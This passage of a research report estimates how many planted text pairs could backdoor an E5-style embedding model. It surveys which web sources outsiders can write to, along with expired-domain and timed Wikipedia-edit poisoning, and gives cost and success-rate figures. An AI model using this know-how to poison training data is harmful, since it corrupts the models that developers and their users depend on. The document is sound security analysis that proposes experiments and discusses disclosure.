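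The figure of 250 is harder to apply to embedding models, because a planted document provides much more training signal than a planted pair. Each document that Souly and colleagues planted contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, and the model had to predict every one, so 250 documents supplied about 160,000 predictions. Each time training uses an E5 query, the model makes one prediction, choosing the matching passage from a set of candidates, so 250 planted pairs would supply about 600 predictions over the whole run.

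The behaviour is also different. Any gibberish from a language model counts as success, but an embedder has to place triggered queries closer to a particular group of texts than to all the other documents in the search corpus. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more planted data. They did find that the number of planted examples also mattered most for a trigger that switches the model from English to German, which is a more specific change than producing gibberish.

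Finally, the effect of a planted pair depends on the other pairs in its batch, whereas a language model's loss on one document doesn't depend on the other documents.

### The arithmetic for E5

One pass through E5's 270 million pairs takes about 8,240 of the run's 20,000 batches, so training uses each pair about 2.4 times on average. The table assumes that the planted pairs are spread evenly and that training samples every source equally.

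| Planted pairs | Share of the data | Average number per batch | Batches with at least one, out of 20,000 | Chance that a planted pair shares its batch with another | Total uses in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 0.0001% | 0.03, or one in every 30 batches | 650 | 3% | 660 |
| 2,700 | 0.001% | 0.33 | 5,600 | 28% | 6,600 |
| 27,000 | 0.01% | 3.3 | 19,200 | 96% | 66,000 |

Because E5 sampled its sources unevenly, a planted Reddit pair would probably have more influence than these averages suggest. Planted pairs would also share a batch more often if a developer filled each batch from a single source. If all 270 were on Reddit, which supplied 60 million of the pairs, the chance that a given planted pair shares a batch with another would rise from 3% to about 14%.

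Planted pairs in the same batch push each other apart, and the loss function gives an idea of how much this matters. Let *P* be the total probability that the model gives to all the planted passages in the batch, including the query's own, and let *c* be a small increase in the query's similarity to every one of them. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -\frac{1-P}{\tau}$$

This is the earlier formula for a single pair with *P* in place of *p*. Training keeps pulling triggered queries towards the planted passages as a group until *P* is close to 1. If a batch holds four planted passages and the query is equally similar to all 32,768 passages, *P* is about 0.01%, so the attack loses almost none of its pull. The pull weakens seriously only when the planted passages together have most of the probability, and by then they already outrank the ordinary passages in the batch.

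The formula suggests that crowding would be a minor problem for mismatched pairs in E5, even with 27,000 of them, and results on image-caption models agree. Carlini and Terzis planted 300 pairs in each of two datasets, one of 50,000 pairs and one of 3 million. In batches of 1,024, that came to about six planted pairs per batch in the smaller dataset and one in every ten batches in the larger, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both. Souly and colleagues found that language models needed more planted samples when these were packed densely into batches, but they saw this only when planted samples made up at least a tenth of a batch. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and that packing the samples together means fewer updates include them.

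If an attack's success depends on how many separate updates include a planted pair, an attacker would need more pairs against E5 than against CLIP, because E5's training makes fewer passes over its data. E5's run has only 20,000 updates, and 270 planted pairs would take part in about 650 of them. The 300 pairs that gave a 50% success rate in CLIP were used 9,000 times over 30 passes. To match that number of uses in E5, an attacker would need about 3,700 pairs. The same calculation for the "zx" backdoor, which had 100 pairs and 10 passes, gives about 410.

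These estimates are rough because they count a repeated pair the same as a new one, although a new one probably teaches the model more. They also ignore batch size. Each pair contributes only 1/32,768 of the average loss in an E5 batch, compared with 1/1,024 in the models of Carlini and Terzis, and it's uncertain how much the training algorithm's settings make up for that.

This evidence suggests that an attacker would more likely need a few hundred to a few thousand mismatched pairs with a rare trigger than 27,000, because the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the data in nearly every test that separated the two. There is no comparable evidence for true pairs with a trigger added. The text and code experiments with such pairs poisoned at least 5% of the training data and often had limited success. All these numbers refer to pairs that reach training. An attacker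 would have to write more, since collectors miss some text and filters remove some.

### What fine-tuning might undo

E5's developers fine-tune the model on clean, labelled data after pretraining, which could weaken a backdoor and raise the number of pairs needed. When Graf and colleagues trained their poisoned language models to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of its planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This is weak evidence about embedders because the planted preference had no trigger, and because instruction tuning teaches a language model a new task, whereas E5's fine-tuning continues with a contrastive loss. A rare trigger would also seldom appear in the fine-tuning data, so there would be few examples to correct the model's response to it. Zhang and colleagues made four attacks on language models with 0.1% of the data, and three still had a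 measurable effect after the models had been trained as chatbots. The attack meant to bypass safety training did not. The "zx" backdoor is again the closest case to an embedder. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned CLIP model on 100,000 clean pairs, using a method designed to remove backdoors, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 93% to 91%. On the noisier collection, it fell from 71% to 58%. E5's fine-tuning also uses hard negatives, and none of these studies tested their effect on a backdoor left over from pretraining.

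### The missing experiment

To find the number for text embedders, researchers would have to pretrain one on web-mined pairs with a recipe like E5's and plant pairs containing a trigger. They could try 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 planted pairs, first in a dataset of 27 million and then in one of 270 million. Because 300 pairs in the smaller dataset are the same share as 3,000 in the larger, the results would help show whether the attack depends on the number of planted pairs or their share of the data. Comparing rare triggers with common words would show whether clean uses of a word protect it from poisoning. Comparing mismatched pairs with true ones would show how much less effective the attack is when it uses pairs that a consistency filter is likely to keep.

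Researchers should test the attack in a realistic search, measuring how often a triggered query returns the chosen kind of text among the top few results from millions of passages, compared with a clean model trained in the same way. They would need to measure this before and after fine-tuning, and repeat the training several times, because results near the threshold vary a lot between runs. In the CLIP model with 5 million parameters, for instance, the same attack sometimes worked fully and sometimes hardly at all.

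This would take a large but feasible amount of compute. The largest E5 model took about 3,000 GPU-hours to pretrain, and Carlini and Terzis used about 10,000 for their main backdoor test. Planting several triggers in one model, each with a different number of pairs, would require less compute. Carlini and colleagues similarly attacked 20 pictures in a single run. The triggers might interfere with each other, so a few runs with only one trigger would be a useful check.

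No one appears to have published such an experiment. Recent work on poisoning contrastive pretraining still focuses on images and captions. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses the CLIP experiments as its main example of an attacker with limited access to the pretraining data. *BadCLIP++* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only the training data, as an outsider would, but its planted pairs are also images with text.

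## Which sources of text pairs can outsiders write to?

An attacker who wanted to place a few thousand pairs in E5's training data could have tried Reddit, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia or Common Crawl, where anyone with an account or a website can publish. These four sources supplied about 172 million of E5's 270 million pairs, or 64%. Scientific papers supplied another third. News sites, where staff normally write everything, supplied about 1%.

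The sources differ in how much of a pair one outsider can write, what makes the software treat two texts as related, and who might reject or remove the texts.

| Source | Who writes the first text | Who writes the second text | What links them | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts and comments | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account, including the same person | The comment appears under the post | Moderators and votes |
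| Question-and-answer sites | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account, including the same person | The answer appears under the question | Votes and moderators |
| Encyclopedia sections | Volunteer editors | Volunteer editors | The passage appears under the heading | Other editors, who can undo a change |
| Paper titles and abstracts | The paper's authors | The same authors | Both belong to one paper | Account rules, moderation and, at journals, peer review |
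| Citation pairs | Authors of the citing paper | Authors of the cited paper | An entry in the reference list | The same checks, which rarely cover references |
| Web page titles and passages | The site's owner | The owner, and sometimes commenters | Both are on one page | The crawler's choice of pages |
| Search and click logs | People who search | The owner of the page they click | Enough people click the same result | Minimum numbers of users, and any detection of fake clicks |

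### Votes and length limits

On Reddit, an attacker can control a whole text pair by writing both the post and the comment, or only the second text by replying to a stranger's post. Volunteer moderators have a large say in what happens on the site, as ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* points out. But they enforce their own communities' rules, and a harmless-looking exchange with an odd word in it may not break those rules.

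Wang and colleagues dropped Reddit comments that scored below 1 or were longer than 4,096 characters. Each new comment starts with a score of 1 because Reddit counts the author's own vote, so the score rule removes only comments that readers have voted down. These include many insults and off-topic replies. A comment that nobody else voted on passes the score rule, even though the dataset's summary describes the Reddit pairs as posts with "upvoted" comments.

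The length rule is even less relevant to security. A comment of 4,096 characters is about 700 words, far more than the 128 tokens that E5 processed. The rule removes very long comments and keeps shorter ones regardless of content.

Stack Exchange is harder to poison. Wang and colleagues took only upvoted answers, and users can't vote for their own posts, so at least one other account has to upvote an answer. Stack Exchange also bans some kinds of content. At the end of 2022, its site Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT because they could harm the site and its users, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*.

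Requiring votes probably hinders some attacks more than others. Readers are unlikely to upvote a reply about Iron Age forts under a question about Python, so the rule works against mismatched pairs, which did far better in the code-search experiments. A correct answer with an unusual word added could still earn votes by being useful. However, a vote total doesn't show whether the accounts that voted belong to independent readers.

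Wang and colleagues chose these rules to improve the average quality of a huge collection, and a rule can do that while missing many bad pairs. E5 would probably still train well if 1% of its 270 million pairs were junk, but that 1% is 2.7 million pairs, about a thousand times as many as an attacker might need. A security check would have to catch a few thousand pairs that someone had deliberately made to look normal.

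### Encyclopedia sections and web pages

In E5's Wikipedia pairs, an outsider would usually control only the passage, because most article names and section headings already exist. Wikipedia does not generally review edits before they appear, and relies mainly on other editors to notice and undo bad ones. That protects a dataset only if the bad edit is undone before someone copies the encyclopedia. Wang and colleagues used a copy that other researchers had already released, so an edit made after that copy was taken could not have reached E5.

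The owner of a web page can write its title and text without approval from an editor or moderator. In this respect, Common Crawl is the most open of E5's large sources. Wang and colleagues used one snapshot from 2022, so the crawler had to have visited a page by then for it to be included. They considered pairing two passages from the same page as well as pairing the title with a passage. If a page carries comments, someone other than the owner could therefore have written one or both texts in a pair.

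They ran the snapshot through existing software that identifies languages, removes duplicates and filters text with a language model. The last step dropped passages with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Garbled text and lists of keywords tend to have high perplexity, but fluent prose has low perplexity even when someone wrote it to influence a model. Removing duplicates might hinder an attacker more, since it stops a passage copied across many sites from counting many times, but it wouldn't stop someone who wrote a different passage for each page.

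### Papers and preprints

A paper's authors write both its title and its abstract, so one party again controls the whole pair. How hard it is to publish the paper depends on where they submit it. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to generate 20 articles about fake news, listed an invented scientist at an invented university as the author, and tried to post them on four sites.

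| Site | Creating an account | Posting the articles | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Refused: a new account needs a credible institution's email address or another scientist's endorsement | Never reached | |
| Authorea | No verification | Accepted after two days of moderation | Deleted the account and the articles two weeks later |
| OSF | No verification | Accepted after two days of moderation | Left the articles up |
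| ResearchGate | Asked for proof of research activity, but apparently didn't check it | Accepted instantly | Left the articles up |

Google Scholar indexed the articles and credited the invented scientist with 380 citations. Some of those citations were to papers that existed only as entries in the generated reference lists. After Authorea deleted its copies, Google Scholar kept counting the citations from them. In *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas had already used false papers to raise citation counts on the service.

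E5's scientific pairs came from S2ORC, a separate collection, so these experiments don't show that planted papers would have reached E5. A more selective database can also leave out much of the suspicious material. Ibrahim and colleagues picked five scientists with highly irregular citation records and compared their citation counts on Google Scholar and Scopus, which indexes only journals selected by an independent board. On average, the five had 96% fewer citations on Scopus in their peak year, versus 43% fewer for similar scientists with ordinary records. Developers who build pairs from a selective index would probably be much less exposed to planted papers than those who gather every document that looks like a paper.

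arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has recently tightened its rules. Since October 1, 2026, it has limited each submitter to two papers a month, in every subject. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The server received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to Avasthi (2026), a submitter can also have no more than three submissions active at once, and rejected papers count towards the monthly total.

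arXiv introduced its submission limit to relieve its moderators, but the limit would also slow down anyone who tried to plant papers in bulk. At 24 papers a year, a single submitter would need more than 12 years to post 300 title-and-abstract pairs. However, the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so it doesn't cap a group's output. It also covers only arXiv and doesn't affect papers already posted, which arXiv treats as part of the permanent record.

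### Citations that nobody checks

With citation pairs, an outsider writes less of the text but can freely choose the link, because the citing author alone decides what goes in the reference list. Someone could therefore tie new text to a well-known paper, but couldn't put a trigger into that paper's title or abstract. Wang and colleagues also chose at random which side of a citation pair to use as the query, so the citing author wouldn't control that choice.

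One paper can produce many such pairs, because E5 matched a paper's title with the titles of papers it cites, and its abstract with their abstracts. A paper that cites 30 others in the dataset could supply up to 30 pairs of titles and 30 pairs of abstracts, plus the pair formed by its own title and abstract. At arXiv's new limit, one submitter could in principle supply about 1,500 pairs a year this way. These would be less useful to an attacker than 1,500 separate pairs, because each paper's pairs reuse the same title and abstract. The image-caption experiments suggest that training could fit them by moving the vector of the repeated text instead of learning a trigger. E5 also sampled scientific pairs less often than Reddit pairs.

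*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how closely anyone checks reference lists. The researchers looked for titles that don't exist among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even before chatbots came into wide use, a small share of titles matched no database, so they counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, that increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. They estimate that their four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

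Zhao and colleagues' data included 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. These contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers. Since arXiv's process isn't designed to audit references, this suggests that moderators were catching poor papers in general. Even so, an estimated 79% of the invented references got through moderation. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, where 85% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

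Other studies have also found fabricated references in published papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found non-existent references in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* which found that the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

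Most of these references probably come from authors who didn't check a chatbot's output. They are not themselves poisoned pairs, because a paper that doesn't exist has no abstract to pair with anything. But a nonexistent paper should be the easiest kind of bad reference to spot, since a reviewer only has to look it up. To notice that a real paper is unrelated to the text citing it, someone has to read both, and Zhao and colleagues say that reliable ways to detect this automatically are still being developed.

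People already plant irrelevant citations for money. Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 citations for an invented scientist from a company that sells them. The citations appeared in five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, although the scientist's subject was fake news. Two of the five papers cited none of their listed references in the main text. People who buy citations want better careers, and nothing suggests that they intend to affect embedding models, but their citations would create mismatched pairs in any dataset that included the papers.

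arXiv now also threatens authors with a one-year suspension if they submit unchecked AI output. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", as its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026), and invented references are one example. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) support the policy but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data end in August 2025, so they don't show whether the ban or the monthly limit has reduced the number of bad references. Neither rule is aimed at real papers cited for no good reason.

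### Search and click logs

Search engine click logs pair a query with a web page that a person judged to fit it. E5's web pairs didn't include click logs, but search engine companies have long trained ranking systems on their own logs.

The best-known public click dataset is ORCAS, which Craswell, Campos and colleagues (2020), in *ORCAS*, built from a sample of 26 months of logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing. One pair joins the query "why is the sky blue" to a page on a science education site. They made the pairs in several steps:

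1. They took clicks by English-speaking users in the United States and dropped those followed by signs of disappointment, such as leaving the page quickly.
2. They merged the remaining clicks into a list of queries and the pages people had clicked for them, without recording how often.
3. They kept a page only if it was among the 3.2 million documents in an existing research collection.
4. They kept a query only if *k* different users had typed it, and left out results that fewer than *k* users had clicked. They don't publish *k*, but describe it as high.
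5. They removed queries that might be offensive, such as those related to pornography or hate speech.

This left 18.8 million pairs, joining 10.4 million queries to 1.4 million pages.

The minimum number of users is meant to protect privacy, because publishing a query that only one person has ever typed might expose something about them. It also makes poisoning harder, because an attacker would have to imitate many different users who all typed the same query and clicked the same page. Restricting the pages to an existing collection prevents anyone from adding a new page of their own. But the published filters don't distinguish real people from automated accounts. Bing may screen out fake traffic before it stores the logs, though Craswell and colleagues don't describe such a step.

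An attacker might not need fake clicks. People click results near the top of the page more often, and Craswell and colleagues didn't correct for this, arguing that results with at least *k* clicks tend to be relevant whatever their position. A site owner who got a page to rank higher on Bing would collect more clicks from real users, and some of those clicks could become pairs. No one seems to have published a test of how many fake clicks, or how large a change in ranking, it would take to put a chosen pair into a dataset like ORCAS.

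MS MARCO, one of the datasets used to fine-tune E5, also starts from real queries, but human assessors decided which passages answered them. An outsider could write a page that the search engine finds, but an assessor would still have to accept it as an answer. The assessors checked only the text they saw. For a research competition, organisers later extended the labels from passages to whole documents. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) notes that they had captured the documents at a different time from the passages, so the two may not match.

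Developers outside the search companies have few other logs to choose from. AOL released about 20 million queries in 2006 and withdrew them after some of the users became identifiable. Microsoft's MSN logs from the same year came with a time limit that has expired. The Russian search engine Yandex released 35 million search sessions but replaced the words and addresses with numbers, which makes the sessions useless for training a text embedder. Sogou, a Chinese search engine, released about 25 million queries, almost all in Chinese.

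The companies' private logs are larger. Craswell and colleagues list one with 100 million pairs of queries and pages. An outsider can add to such a log by searching and clicking, but can't see which of those clicks the company keeps or treats as fraudulent.

### Restrictions on collecting the data

Since Wang and colleagues built E5's dataset, Reddit and Stack Exchange have made it much harder to collect their text in bulk, but not correspondingly harder to post. Outsiders can still write on both sites, but fewer developers can legitimately obtain new posts.

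E5's Reddit pairs came from Pushshift, an independent archive that held 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments by 2019 and let anyone download them. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023. Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* now requires users to certify that they are Reddit moderators and will use the data only for moderation. According to the volunteer group Archive Team, Reddit also stopped people from saving its pages to the Internet Archive in August 2025, because AI companies had been scraping them from there. Reddit has made agreements with Google and OpenAI.

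Unofficial copies of Reddit data still circulate. Context7's *Arctic Shift* describes a community archive of posts and comments going back to 2005. A developer who wants recent Reddit pairs can pay for access or use a volunteer-run archive, which may not reflect moderators' removals.

Stack Exchange used to publish complete copies of its sites through the Internet Archive, where E5's developers got theirs. The last open release was in April 2024, according to heise. Users must now log in to download a copy, and must agree that it is for their own use and that they won't use it to train a large language model. Some users object that the licence on their posts forbids extra conditions. The terms don't mention embedding models, though many recent ones start from a large language model.

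Stack Overflow also discourages collection by limiting how fast a visitor can download pages and by using robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay away (*ongoing community data protection*, 2024). If large, well-moderated sites block crawlers and small ones don't, new web datasets could end up with a higher share of pages that no one but the owner has checked. These restrictions alone don't show how much the mix of text in web crawls has changed.

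Volunteers continue to re-upload the Stack Exchange data and have reported false entries in it. According to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), the company began adding "watermarking/data poisoning" to its official copies with the June 30, 2025 release. The volunteers list the known patterns so that others can filter them out, and had found none in the December release when they uploaded it. Such watermarks would help the company trace who had passed on a copy, and there is no sign that it meant to plant a backdoor. But a developer who used the June copy without filtering could have trained on invented text that no user had posted or voted on.

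New posts can't poison a frozen archive such as E5's Reddit data, which run from 2018 to August 2022. But the archive preserves anything that someone planted during those years, and every developer who reuses it takes on the same risk. Later moderation may not help, because a comment that a moderator deleted after the archive copied it could still be in the data that developers download today. *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* notes that Pushshift had trouble keeping up with deletion requests, and that some people used it specifically to find deleted messages. PullPush, a successor that inherited Pushshift's data, includes posts that users or moderators later removed, according to the web-archiving service Archivarix.

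## Can an attacker change the data between its listing and its use?

An attacker can change what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it, so a page that was harmless when the dataset's makers found it may contain something else when a developer downloads it. This is called split-view poisoning. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes a short-lived edit just before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot keeps the edit after moderators remove it. Carlini and colleagues studied both attacks in the same work as their test on 400 million images.

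The researchers didn't poison any data that other people would use. They bought some expired domains and counted the requests to them, made no edits to Wikipedia, and trained on planted images only in their own copy of a dataset. They didn't study text pairs. Split-view poisoning is probably a smaller danger for text pairs than for images, because text is small enough for developers to share the text itself instead of links to it, but frontrunning applies directly to pairs made from Wikipedia.

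### Expired domains

LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. Makers of such lists usually leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. A developer who wants to train on the list runs a program that downloads each image from its address.

The images can change even though the list of addresses stays the same. Domain names are leased for a limited time, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner's server receives every request for the old addresses and can return any image. The new owner doesn't need to know when a developer will download the dataset, because every later download goes to the same server.

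Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over by buying expired domains. They looked up every domain in May and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar was offering the name for sale, leaving out names that resellers already held. They later added three datasets released after the first version of their paper, including RefinedWeb.

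| Dataset | Size | Released | Data on expired domains | Data on domains that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, photographs of celebrities | 60,000 | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| RefinedWeb | 276 million | 2023 | 0.24% | At least 0.02% |

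Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones aren't safe either. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, so some of the domains they collected first had time to expire.

An attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying domains for $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M, while Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 for each attack on a single picture. But the attacker can't change the captions, most of which will be unrelated to the target. For their training test, the researchers had to search for suitable captions among images whose domains cost $1,000 in total.

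This attack reaches only people who download the dataset after the domains change hands. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of the original ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of that visitor's requests also had to be for images in the dataset, which ruled out ordinary web crawlers. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, since the method misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses.

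### Lists of addresses and finished text

RefinedWeb, a collection of web text for training the Falcon language models, is the dataset in the table most similar to text pairs. Carlini and colleagues don't say which of its addresses they counted. The two datasets they added with it mix text with images, so the addresses may belong to pictures on the web pages. If so, a new owner could replace a picture but not the text around it. The 0.24% figure therefore doesn't show that anyone could rewrite part of RefinedWeb's text.

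Makers of text datasets have less reason than makers of image datasets to publish only web addresses, because text takes up much less storage. The five billion images in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. E5's 270 million text pairs would take up roughly 0.3 terabytes, little enough for an ordinary disk, if each text were cut to the 128 tokens that the model reads. Copyright and privacy can still discourage people from sharing the text itself.

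| What the dataset contains | Example | When the content stops changing | What a new site owner can change for later users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of images, with captions | LAION-400M | When each developer downloads it | The image, but not the caption |
| Queries, with addresses of pages | ORCAS, if a developer fetches the pages again | When each developer downloads it | The page's text, but not the query |
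| Addresses of pages that supply both title and passage | A list of pages for developers to crawl themselves | When each developer downloads it | Both texts of the pair |
| The text itself | The forum archives behind E5 | When someone makes the first copy | Nothing |

E5's large sources all came as stored copies, so someone who bought a domain after those copies existed couldn't have changed what Wang and colleagues trained on. But developers who reuse stored copies can still get a planted page after the site's owner has removed it, unlike developers who download pages from a list of addresses.

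A developer who does crawl a list of pages would be more exposed with text pairs than with images, because a page's owner controls both texts in a pair and doesn't have to find existing captions that fit. If E5's 69 million pairs from Common Crawl had existed only as a list of addresses, and expired domains were as common and cheap as in LAION-400M, an attacker could have controlled about 6,900 pairs for $60 a year. The image experiments suggest an attack might need a few hundred to a few thousand.

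### Common Crawl

Poisoning Common Crawl resembles both attacks in some ways. Common Crawl's crawler revisits the web about once a month and stores each page as it was at the time of the visit. Changing a page after an archive is released affects only later archives. An attacker therefore has to change the page before the crawler visits, as in frontrunning, but does not need to time the change precisely because no moderator will undo it.

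Carlini and colleagues describe how an attacker could use an expired domain here, though they didn't try it. If the crawler already has the domain on record, it may return, store whatever the new owner has put there, and follow links to new pages. The crawler didn't visit the researchers' own domains very often. One domain accounted for more than 90% of the crawl records, while others bought as early as 2020 received relatively little traffic over three years. But their servers deliberately returned errors, which may have made the crawler visit less.

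An expired domain may not help an attacker much. The crawl from September and October 2022 covered 3.15 billion pages, and 1.3 billion of their addresses (about 41%) had not appeared in any earlier crawl. Anyone with a website can therefore hope to get new pages into the archive, although the crawler selects which pages to visit.

A small amount of text can make up a much larger share of a dataset selected from Common Crawl than of Common Crawl itself. Carlini and colleagues calculated that one megabyte of planted text would be 0.00000025% of Common Crawl. If it got through the selection process, it would be 0.0012% of the English text in CC-100, a multilingual dataset taken from the crawls, and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. At about 4.5 characters per token, one megabyte of English is enough for roughly 1,700 passages of the length that E5 reads. An attacker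 therefore has to write only a modest number of pages, and getting them through the filters is harder.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps. An edit can reach a training set only if it is in place when a dump copies the article. Editors undo most obvious vandalism within hours, so vandalism added at a random time will usually be gone before the next dump copies the article.

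When Carlini and colleagues studied them, the English dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each worked through its own range of articles in order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the starting time, and the speed hardly changed from one dump to the next. If one dump reached an article nine hours after it started, the next would also reach it after about nine hours. For article *i*,

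$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where $t_i$ is the time at which the new dump copies the article, $t_0$ is the time at which the dump starts, and "prev" marks the same two times for the previous dump.

The dumps don't record when the program copied each article, so the researchers estimated this from public edit times. The program must have copied an article after the last edit in the copy and before the first edit missing from it. Those two edits are often days apart, but the program copies articles in a fixed order, which narrows the range. If an article near the start of the queue includes an edit from 9:10, the program can't have reached any later article before 9:10. If an article further along lacks an edit from 9:50, the program had already copied all the earlier ones by 9:50.

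The researchers fitted a straight line through these ranges to estimate when the previous dump had copied each article, with an average error of at most 27 minutes. Most of their predictions for the next dump were within about 30 minutes of the copying times they later worked out.

They also needed to know how long a bad edit lasts. Making test edits would have harmed Wikipedia, so they searched 18 months of real edits for the comments editors typically leave when they undo a change, and assumed that each edit with such a comment undid the one just before it. About 35% of these reverts came more than 30 minutes after the edit they undid, and about 32% more than an hour after.

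### What the 6.5% estimate means

An attacker's edit can fail in two ways. It can come too late, after the dump has copied the article, or so early that an editor reverts it before the dump arrives. Making the edit earlier lowers the first risk and raises the second. Slightly rearranged, the researchers' formula for the share of edits that succeed is

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\Big(1 - r\big(\hat{t}_i + a,\; t_i^{\text{high}}\big)\Big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{t}_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]$$

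Here *D* is the set of articles and |*D*| is their number. The predicted copying time is $\hat{t}_i$, and *a* is how far the attacker shifts the edit from that time, with negative values for earlier edits. The true copying time lies between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The function *r* gives the probability that an editor reverts the edit between the two times in its brackets. The last factor is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time and 0 otherwise.

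This is a strict test. Suppose a dump copied an article sometime between 10:00 and 10:50. An edit at 10:05 counts as a failure, even though the dump may not have copied the article until 10:40. An edit at 9:55 counts as a success only if it would have lasted until 10:50. The researchers tried a range of values for *a*, and the best gave a success rate of 6.5%.

They describe this as being able to poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, but an attacker would have to edit every article once. They add that edit rate limits and IP bans would probably prevent an attack on this scale, and that they chose the best value of *a* in hindsight. On the other hand, the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could restore the edit after each revert.

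The 6.5% figure also seems low compared with another in the same paper. Carlini and colleagues report that editors make 90% of reverts within a day. If so, an edit made a full day early should still be there about 10% of the time, even without careful timing. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The advantage of good timing could be considerably larger than 6.5% suggests, since nearly a third of the reverted edits lasted more than an hour.

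For embedding models, the success rate per edit matters more than the share of Wikipedia that is poisoned. If 6.5% of malicious edits reach a dump, an attacker would need about 4,600 attempts to get 300 edits in, and about 46,000 to get 3,000 in. E5 makes a pair from each section of an article, so an edit that changes several sections could supply several pairs and reduce the number of attempts needed. Even so, Wikipedia's editors would be unlikely to miss thousands of bad edits within a day.

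Non-English Wikipedias may be easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 of them and found success rates between 0.95% and 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The rate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, so a multilingual embedder could be more exposed for both reasons.

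### Edits that nobody hurries to undo

Frontrunning is useful for edits that editors would quickly recognise as bad, such as a passage about Iron Age forts in an article on Python. A correct passage with an unusual word in it might stay up for weeks, so its author wouldn't need to predict when the snapshot will be taken.

Wikimedia's own data suggest that many reverted edits last until the next dump. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, xcollazo (2026), a member of Wikimedia's data team, counted reverted edits across all Wikimedia sites, including Wikipedia in every language and Wiktionary. Editors undid 55% of them within 48 hours and another 15% within 30 days, while 13% lasted more than a year. Of all the reverted edits, 35% were undone in a later calendar month than they were made, so a dump on the 1st of the month would probably have included them.

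These reverts are much slower than the ones Carlini and colleagues found, at least partly because the methods differ. xcollazo counted an edit as reverted when the page later returned to exactly the same text as before, so the count includes ordinary disagreements and reorganisations as well as vandalism, over the whole history of the sites. Carlini and colleagues looked at the English Wikipedia over 18 months and always assumed that a revert was undoing the most recent edit, which made some reverts look faster than they were. The 35% is therefore weak evidence of how long vandalism lasts. It is more relevant to edits that look like ordinary work, which an attacker using true pairs would make.

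### Changes to the dumps since 2023

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. The paper suggests copying articles in random order or holding each dump back while editors review it. Wikimedia has since changed how it makes the dumps, but neither measure appears among the changes.

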